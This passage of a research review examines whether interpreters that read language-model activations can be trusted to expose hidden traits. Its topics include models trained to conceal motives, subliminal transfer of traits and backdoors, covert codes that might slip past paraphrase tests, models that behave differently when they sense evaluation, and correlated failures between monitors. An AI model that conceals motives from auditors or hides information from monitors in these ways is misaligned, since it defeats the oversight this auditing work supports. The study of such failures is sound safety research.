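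The other result comes from the audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden motive. Its NLA started from weights trained to conceal the motive, yet the NLA's descriptions revealed it. Either NLA training weakened the concealment or the NLA's task didn't trigger it. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the trained verbalizer about its motive in an ordinary conversation. If it still denied the motive there, the tendency to conceal would have survived without affecting its descriptions.

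### Whether the interpreter's prompt triggers it

A subject that conceals things has usually learned to do so in conversations with users, which look very different from an interpreter's prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give their verbalizer a fixed prompt that describes the verbalizer as a "meticulous AI researcher" studying an activation from a language model, without naming the model. To protect the subject deliberately, the verbalizer would have to recognise that the activation came from a model whose aims it shared.

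A familiar cue might be enough to trigger a simple inherited habit. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, the question to the oracle was "What is the secret word in this text?", which resembles the requests that strict Taboo models learn to refuse. Oracle questions may therefore be more likely than an NLA's fixed prompt to trigger such a habit, especially if they ask directly about what the subject is hiding.

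Small changes in a prompt can greatly change trained behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B that learned to add the symbol § to its answer when it believes it is being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it added the symbol to 0% of answers with no system prompt, 5% when the prompt identified it as one of the fictional models that behave this way, and 94.3% when the prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation. An auditor who tests an interpreter with only one wording could likewise miss a tendency that another wording would trigger.

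### Whether the training signal removes it

Training an activation oracle penalises it for concealing something only if the training answers mention that thing. An oracle that started as a copy of a model that denies knowing its user's gender could learn to report gender from training questions about users. But the builder can't write answers about an aim that nobody has discovered. Training would encourage openness on other questions, and the auditor would have to hope that the openness extends to the hidden aim.

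Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA's verbalizer "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest", because it has an incentive to encode the whole activation. They are comparing an NLA with asking the subject whether it thinks it is being tested, where the answer depends on the subject's honesty. The verbalizer is rewarded for helping to rebuild the activation, so if the activation contains a hidden motive, leaving it out should make the reconstruction worse.

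How strong this incentive is depends on how often the motive appears in the training data. Suppose mentioning the motive would explain a share $c$ of the variance in activations that contain it, and a share $p$ of training activations do. Never mentioning it then lowers the average FVE by about

$$p\,c$$

With $c = 0.02$ and $p = 0.01$, the loss is 0.0002, so the FVE falls from 0.7000 to 0.6998. The Claude NLAs trained mostly on ordinary text and otherwise on transcripts of earlier Claude models, so a motive that affects only the subject's own conversations could easily be that rare.

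A verbalizer that describes everything would earn almost the same reward as one that describes everything except the hidden motive. The argument that the verbalizer will be honest depends on it learning a general habit of describing everything, including the motive. This is plausible, because a rule without an exception is simpler to learn. But a copy of a model that conceals its motive may start with that exception already learned. If it still avoids the topic after the warm start, the Kullback–Leibler penalty would discourage it from changing.

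A verbalizer can also earn a high reward while making false claims, since the NLA with the deliberately false warm start still reconstructed activations well. A verbalizer that misled intentionally could do the same, though this result is not evidence of such an intention.

The interpreter could also earn the reward without informing the auditor by conveying the motive in a code that only the reconstructor understands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But a code for one rare motive would contribute so little to FVE that these tests could miss it.

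The same researchers have some evidence that NLAs reveal what a subject leaves unsaid. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and checked whether any of the NLA's descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses had at least one such description, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. In real coding sessions, 4% of responses had one. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the NLA's measurements in the expected direction.

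This supports the claim that an NLA can describe unspoken content, but Opus 4.6 may simply not have mentioned its suspicion. The audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 model is only one case, but it tests the honesty argument more directly because researchers had trained that model to conceal its motive.

### What readings of secret-keeping models can establish

Karvonen and colleagues' oracles uncovered secrets in several kinds of models that conceal information. One was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows encoded instructions while hiding them from the user. The oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. In all these tests, the oracle's starting weights came from the ordinary instruction-tuned model.

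These results show that a subject's activations can reveal a secret that the subject conceals in its replies. They don't test whether an interpreter could inherit that concealment, because the interpreters' starting weights had no such tendency. Inherited concealment also can't explain a failure by an interpreter that starts from such weights. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, for example, the oracles started from the base model and could not reliably tell when the subject believed it was being evaluated. If the oracles had started from the subject, the same failure might have looked like inherited concealment.

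Fewer experiments have used an interpreter that started from the trained model. The table compares them with Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

| Interpreter's starting model | Starting model conceals something | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | No | Found some secrets of concealing subjects |
| Italian-food or submarine model | No | Missed its own quirk more often than other oracles did |
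| Taboo model | Yes | Found its own secret much less often than an ordinary oracle did |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive | Yes | Described the motive |

Fornasiere and colleagues trained the Italian-food models to prefer Italian food, but not to hide the preference. These models' oracles still missed it, so an interpreter can fail to report a trait without having inherited a habit of hiding it. The Taboo models have both a trait and a habit of hiding it, so it is harder to tell why their oracles fail. An inherited habit of secrecy could also explain why these oracles tended to do worse on other Taboo models' secrets, but so could learning to ignore features that all Taboo models share.

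None of these experiments directly shows an interpreter inheriting a misaligned aim, meaning one that the subject's developers did not intend. The Claude Haiku 3.5 model's motive comes closest to such an aim, and the interpreter revealed it.

### Traits passed on through training answers

An interpreter could also acquire a trait from its training answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of properly formatted numbers and fine-tune a student model on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may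 say "wolf" much more often than before.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers observe subliminal learning most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two models don't need to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. The trait doesn't have to be a preference either, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) passed to the student.

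Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In one set of tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before fine-tuning. This rose to 50.4% with a LoRA adapter of rank 32 and 46.3% with rank 64, but only 10.3% with rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one used in training. With an empty system prompt, no adapter's rate was above 13.1%.

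None of this work involved activation interpreters, so its consequences for them are inferred. Suppose the subject writes the training answers for its own interpreter. If the interpreter starts from the subject's weights, those answers are unlikely to correct any concealment the two models share. If it starts from a clean ancestor of the subject, the two models still have a common origin, and subliminal learning is most consistent under that condition. The answers could then reintroduce a trait that the builder had avoided by choosing clean weights. Removing answers that mention the trait might not prevent this, because the number sequences transmitted a preference for wolves without mentioning them.

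The dependence on context would offer little protection, because builders train and use an interpreter with similar prompts. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also use rank-64 adapters, and the wolf preference transferred strongly at that rank. A builder who must use the subject's answers could train all the weights instead of an adapter, though the evidence that this prevents transfer comes from small models. An interpreter from another model family would probably be at less risk, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* suggests that some risk would remain.

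Existing interpreters learn from some text written by the subject or a related model. Bauer and colleagues improved their oracle by having it predict text the subject had written, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start summaries for interpreters of other Claude models. Subject-written text may improve accuracy but also pass on the subject's traits, a risk nobody has measured for interpreters. Builders can check for this by training a second interpreter on comparable text from an unrelated model and comparing the two interpreters' traits. They should look beyond the subject's known trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often also pick up related traits.

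An activation may also carry a trait into the interpreter when the interpreter reads it. Nief and colleagues inserted the outputs of MLP blocks from the first half of a fine-tuned model into the original model, which had no adapter. At many token positions, this was enough to reproduce the animal preference. An interpreter usually receives activations differently, but a copy that starts without the trait might still respond to an activation as the subject would, for instance by refusing to answer when the subject was about to refuse.

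### A paired test for inherited concealment

Researchers could test directly for inherited concealment by training two interpreters in the same way, one starting from a concealing model organism and the other from its clean ancestor, and comparing their reports. A third interpreter, starting from a model that has the same trait but admits to it when asked, would help to separate concealment from an ordinary blind spot. If this interpreter misses the trait as often as the one from the concealing model does, the trait itself is probably causing the omission.

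All three interpreters should train on activations from the clean ancestor, because training on the organism's activations could create a blind spot by itself. They also need the same questions, adapter settings and training answers, and an unrelated model should write any answers that don't come directly from existing text. Each interpreter then reads the same activations from the concealing organism.

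Before comparing reports, the researchers should ask each trained interpreter about the trait in an ordinary conversation. If the interpreter made from the concealing model no longer denies having the trait, its training has probably weakened the concealment. A truthful report from it would then be weak evidence of whether an interpreter that still conceals things in conversation would also mislead auditors.

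The comparison should include neutral questions, such as "What is this text about?", and exposing questions, which say that the developer will use the answer to decide whether to retrain the subject. A blind spot should lower reporting of the trait about equally for both. A disposition to protect the subject should lower it more for exposing questions. Let $R_s(q)$ be the percentage of reports that mention the trait when the interpreter started from model $s$ and received question type $q$. The extra drop is

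$$D=\big[R_{\text{conceal}}(\text{neutral})-R_{\text{conceal}}(\text{exposing})\big]-\big[R_{\text{clean}}(\text{neutral})-R_{\text{clean}}(\text{exposing})\big]$$

Suppose the interpreter from the clean ancestor reports the trait 80% of the time on neutral questions and 76% on exposing ones. If the interpreter from the concealing model reports it 50% and 46% of the time, $D$ is zero, which looks like a blind spot. If it reports the trait 50% and 20% of the time, $D$ is 26 percentage points, which suggests a disposition. With 200 independent reports for each of the four percentages, the 95% margin of error for $D$ is at most about 14 points.

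A simple habit of avoiding one word would lower reporting on both kinds of question, so $D$ could miss it. The comparison with the model that admits to its trait would be more useful for finding it. The researchers should also count false reassurances separately from omissions, since an interpreter that calls a biased recommendation impartial is more misleading than one that only describes the laptop.

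Each type of question needs several wordings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. Researchers could avoid giving the answer away by borrowing a method from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They would ask the oracle ten generic questions, then have a language model that hasn't been told the trait try to identify it from the answers.

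That work also found that the way a model organism is trained strongly affects how easily interpretability methods can read it. The test should therefore cover organisms made by several methods. With Qwen3-8B, five pairs of organisms, each with one that conceals and one that openly admits, would require ten oracles, plus one from their shared ancestor. Training the 11 oracles would take about 110 H100-hours, at about 10 each, not counting the training of the organisms.

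## Using two interpreters and estimating how independent they are

An auditor who suspects that a copied interpreter has a blind spot, or has inherited the subject model's tendency to conceal information, can run an independent interpreter on the same activations. This helps if the independent interpreter finds traits that the copy misses, but if both tend to miss the same traits, it adds little and gives the auditor false confidence.

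### What agreement and disagreement show

Suppose a subject recommends a laptop, and both interpreters report that the subject favours one company. Both may have read this in the activation, or they may have made the same guess, as two interpreters could both answer "Italy" for Alice Rossi because of her surname. The auditor can ask both again without the activation. If both still mention favouritism, their agreement is weak evidence.

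If neither reports anything unusual, the subject may have no hidden trait, or both may have missed it.

When the reports conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Li and colleagues found that interpreters generally do better when their activations resemble the subject's, so the independent interpreter will probably be wrong more often. The auditor still knows which activation to investigate, for instance by changing it and checking whether the recommendation changes.

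Free-text reports are hard to compare. *DECODE* (2026) compares explanations of sparse autoencoder features by splitting each one into phrases and grouping phrases with similar meanings. It counts a group as agreement if the phrases come from several explainers. An auditor could compare interpreters' reports the same way, but "an honest recommendation" and "a dishonest recommendation" might end up in one group, so someone should read the matches.

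Repeated answers from one interpreter are a poor substitute for a second interpreter. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for an oracle writing free text. But all twenty answers come from the same weights, so an oracle with a blind spot for a trait could omit it every time.

### How often both miss the same trait

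Suppose each interpreter misses a share $p$ of hidden traits. Record each miss as 1 and each success as 0, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two interpreters' records. The share of traits that both miss is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If each interpreter misses 20% of traits and their errors are independent, $r$ is 0 and both miss $0.2^2$, or 4%, of traits. If $r$ is 0.5, both miss $0.04 + 0.5\times 0.16$, or 12%, so the independent interpreter misses 60% of the traits that the copy misses.

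This affects how much an auditor should trust two reports that find nothing. Suppose the auditor starts with a 30% probability that the subject has a hidden trait, and neither interpreter ever reports a trait that isn't there. One empty report lowers the probability to 7.9%. A second lowers it to 1.7% if the errors are independent, but only to 4.9% if $r$ is 0.5.

Real interpreters also report traits that the subject doesn't have. The next table assumes that each interpreter does this for 10% of subjects without a hidden trait, and that these false reports have the same correlation as the misses.

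| When the auditor acts | Missed traits, $r=0$ | Missed traits, $r=0.5$ | False alarms, $r=0$ | False alarms, $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either interpreter reports a trait | 4% | 12% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Both interpreters report it | 36% | 28% | 1% | 5.5% |

Requiring both interpreters to report a trait misses more traits than using one interpreter. An auditor searching for hidden traits should therefore follow up on any trait that either interpreter reports, then use further tests to remove the false alarms.

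The two interpreters will rarely be equally accurate. If they miss shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, both miss

$$p_A p_B + r\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Suppose the copy misses 20% of real traits, the independent interpreter misses 40%, and $r$ is 0.3. Both then miss 13.9%. If the auditor instead adds a second copy that also misses 20%, but $r$ is 0.8, both miss 16.8%. In this example, the independent interpreter is the more useful addition even though it is less accurate. However, it catches a trait that the copy misses in 6.1% of cases and misses one that the copy finds in 26.1%, so only about one in five disagreements over a real trait occurs because the copy missed it.

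### Estimating the correlation on model organisms

To estimate $r$, an auditor can run both interpreters on model organisms with known traits and count the misses. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the shares that each interpreter misses and $m_{AB}$ the share that both miss. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\hat r=\frac{m_{AB}-m_A m_B}{\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}}$$

This is the phi coefficient, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used to compare the errors of language models acting as judges.

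With few organisms, the estimate is very loose. Suppose there are 20 and each interpreter misses four:

| Organisms that both miss | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.00 |

Changing the result on one organism can move the estimated correlation from near zero to substantial. If the true correlation is 0.5, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.47 with 20 organisms and 0.21 with 100. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 450 organisms. With 20 organisms, the margin covers joint-miss rates from about 4.5% to 19.5%, so the second interpreter could be nearly independent of the first, or it could catch almost nothing the first misses.

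Counting joint misses directly doesn't avoid the problem. With no joint misses among 20 organisms, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still 14%.

The precision of an estimated error correlation depends more on the number of errors than on the number of items tested. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.56 among three accurate judges on 400 items. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.42 to 0.68, because each judge made only about 32 errors.

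Organisms that share a recipe also provide less evidence than the same number of independent organisms would. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the recipe affects how readable an organism is, so two interpreters may succeed or fail together on every organism made with that recipe. Kohli estimated uncertainty by resampling the test items 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. An auditor should instead resample whole groups of organisms with the same ancestor and recipe, which will usually give a wider and more realistic interval.

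The average can also hide a kind of trait that both interpreters always miss. Suppose 10 of 100 organisms have concealed aims, and both interpreters miss all of them. Each also independently misses 10 of the other 90. Each interpreter then misses 20% of the organisms, both miss about 11%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.44. Judging by these averages, a second interpreter seems to help somewhat, but it doesn't help at all with concealed aims. Auditors should look at the shared misses individually, even when there are too few to calculate a separate correlation.

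### Language models from different families make similar mistakes

The best available evidence on shared errors comes from language models that answer questions or judge text. None of the studies below tested activation interpreters.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 12.7% and 33% of the time.

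Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate on the first leaderboard by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Choosing an interpreter from another family would therefore remove only a small part of this agreement. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure called CAPA. It takes the agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and removes the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

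$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two independent interpreters that each miss 20% of traits would both succeed or both fail on $0.8^2+0.2^2$, or 68%, of them. If they do so on 84%, the score is $0.16/0.32$, or 0.5, the same as $r$ in the earlier example. For questions with several possible answers, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

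Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Their preliminary analysis suggests that question difficulty doesn't explain much of this trend, and that switching architectures, for example to Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. They measured this trend on multiple-choice tests, so it may not hold for free-text reports.

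They also tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges' scores correlated with their similarity to the model they were marking, at 0.84 on average. After the researchers controlled for the marked model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

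Kim and colleagues explain that shared errors can cause such favouritism because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Researchers often use language models to grade interpreters' reports. A grader that makes the same mistake as both interpreters would count a joint miss as two successes, which could make the estimated correlation too low. Organisms whose secret is a single known word reduce this risk because a program can check the answer.

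More recent studies measure correlation in a form that fits the joint-miss formula. Kohli tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine agreed on 319 questions, but 9.1% of those answers were wrong. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of judge models and prompts on product data. The last column below applies each correlation to two interpreters that each miss 20%.

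| Pairs of judges | Source | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model and a small open model | Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 5.1% |
| Different families | *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Nine judges, mostly from different families | Kohli | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 10.4% |
| Frontier models from different developers | Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 10.7% |
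| Same family | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 12.5% |

Some of this correlation could come from question difficulty, since any two judges tend to fail on hard questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and the average correlation among frontier models hardly changed on their main data set.

Their results suggest that a difference in capability can matter more than a difference in developer. The six frontier judges were wrong on about 11% of items and the five small open judges on about 34%. By the formula for unequal error rates, two frontier judges from different developers would both be wrong on about 5.3% of items, and a frontier judge and a small one on about 4.8%. A small judge would therefore catch about as many of a frontier judge's errors as another frontier judge would, although it is wrong about three times as often. If the same is true of interpreters, a small independent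 interpreter could be a useful check on a large copy.

Correlations vary greatly between tasks, however. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Forecasts are an extreme case because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among a group of other frontier models. Auditors therefore can't use a value of $r$ from this literature for their own interpreters. The results do show that having different developers is no evidence that $r$ is close to zero.

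### What two interpreters can still share

Two interpreters can have completely different starting weights and still fail for the same reason.

| Shared source | How it could cause a joint failure | What the auditor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Both learned the same false fact and guess it | Little, since most large models learn from similar web text |
| Training answers | The model that wrote them never mentioned hidden motives, so neither interpreter learned to | Use a different model or human annotators for one interpreter |
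| Training activations | All of them contain the trait, so both interpreters learn to ignore it | Train on a clean ancestor's activations, if one exists |
| Activations under audit | The trait is missing from the chosen layer or token position | Read several layers and positions |

The training answers are usually the easiest to change. A builder can keep the same questions and have an unrelated model answer them for the second interpreter. Human annotators would differ more from both models, but they are expensive and can only write answers about things they know.

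Sharing training activations is harder to avoid, because an independent interpreter needs them to learn its projection. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, for example, a blind spot could enter through the subject's adapter even though the decoder comes from another family. If no clean ancestor exists, the auditor could fit the projection on a different layer or different text from those used to train the copy. This might make the two interpreters' errors less similar, but a trait present across all layers and text could still affect both.

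Both interpreters can also rely on text inversion, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes as the usual objection to reading activations in natural language. They will then agree without reading anything the subject has added. Testing both on subjects that have different secrets but are given the same text, as with the Taboo models, would expose the problem.

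Training a second copy with a different random seed changes none of the sources in the table. Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges that differed only in the training seed, and the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

### Readers that don't use a language model

An auditor can also compare an interpreter with a reader that produces no text. A linear probe gives each activation a score

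$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

in which training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A probe for sycophancy learns from activations labelled "sycophantic" or "not sycophantic". It can't guess a country from a surname or invent a motive, and it can detect information that an interpreter represents but doesn't report, as probes did with the Taboo secrets.

The auditor has to choose what the probe should detect and supply labels for it. A sycophancy probe can't reveal a secret word, and it may learn to detect something that accompanies sycophancy in the training examples, such as polite phrasing. If a language model writes the labels, the probe can also learn that model's mistakes.

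A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of traits in advance, because it learns its directions from unlabelled activations. An auditor who hadn't suspected favouritism can therefore notice that a direction for a company's products is active while the subject recommends a laptop. But the autoencoder can miss a trait that has no direction of its own. Language models also usually write the descriptions of its directions, which brings back some of the shared errors the auditor wanted to avoid.

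Barez and colleagues recommend checking a model's self-reports against other interpretability methods and interventions. If an interpreter's output attributes a recommendation to a preference for one company, removing the corresponding direction from the activations should make that recommendation less likely. The same test works for a separate interpreter.

If an auditor trains a probe only after an interpreter has suggested a trait, the probe can help catch a false alarm, but it won't reveal traits the interpreter never suggested. To find missed traits, the auditor needs to train probes for a list of likely traits before reading the interpreter's reports, or to separately search a sparse autoencoder's active directions.

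### An oracle, probes and a lens on the same organism

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compared an activation oracle with two kinds of reader that don't write text. The subject was the version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds the symbol § to its answer when it believes it is being evaluated. The researchers had also trained it not to mention this belief in its written reasoning. Each method had to predict from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear.

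The researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared the scores for the two answers. They also tested ten linear probes, six of which were trained on the base model's written reasoning, which another language model had labelled for signs of evaluation awareness.

The third method was the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. It replaces the remaining layers with an average linear approximation of their effect. The researchers compared the probability it gave to a list of words such as "test" and "benchmark" with the probability it gave to words such as "customer" and "production". The method needs no labelled examples, but someone has to choose the words.

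The researchers built all three methods on the base model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC for each method's best version just before the subject began reasoning. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Data set | Jacobian Lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle | Same question, oracle adapter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
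| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with cues of a test) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

The oracle had the lowest median of the three methods, and its training may have added less than the last column suggests. When the researchers chose the best question and layer for the model without the adapter, its median rose to 0.580, only 0.052 below the oracle's.

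The other two methods weren't reliable either. The researchers also tested 12 neutral directions unrelated to evaluation, choosing their layers as they did for the probes. At this position, the 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's median. The scores in the table are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of ten probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 versions of the oracle's question.

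The ranking depends heavily on BBH, where the first word of the prompt almost determined whether the symbol would appear. Without BBH, the medians are 0.657 for the lens, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the probe, so the oracle moves ahead of the probe. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles match or exceed the best earlier methods on their auditing tests. Some of those tests involve a secret that stays the same in every conversation, whereas this subject's belief changes from prompt to prompt, which may make it harder to detect.

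The probe did much better than the oracle on WildChat but was close to guessing on EvalAwareBench, where the oracle did much better. An auditor who used both might catch cases that either would miss alone. The AUCs don't show whether the two methods were wrong on the same prompts, so we can't estimate $r$ from them. The study also didn't compare the oracle with an independent interpreter or a sparse autoencoder.

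On Triggers, all three methods were close to guessing. An independent interpreter would probably fail there too if the activations at that position don't yet contain the subject's belief. The researchers could test this by training a new probe on the organism's own activations, with the symbol as the label, and testing it on other prompts. If the probe succeeded, the activations would contain the information and the existing methods would have failed to read it. If it failed, the auditor should try other layers and positions before adding another interpreter.
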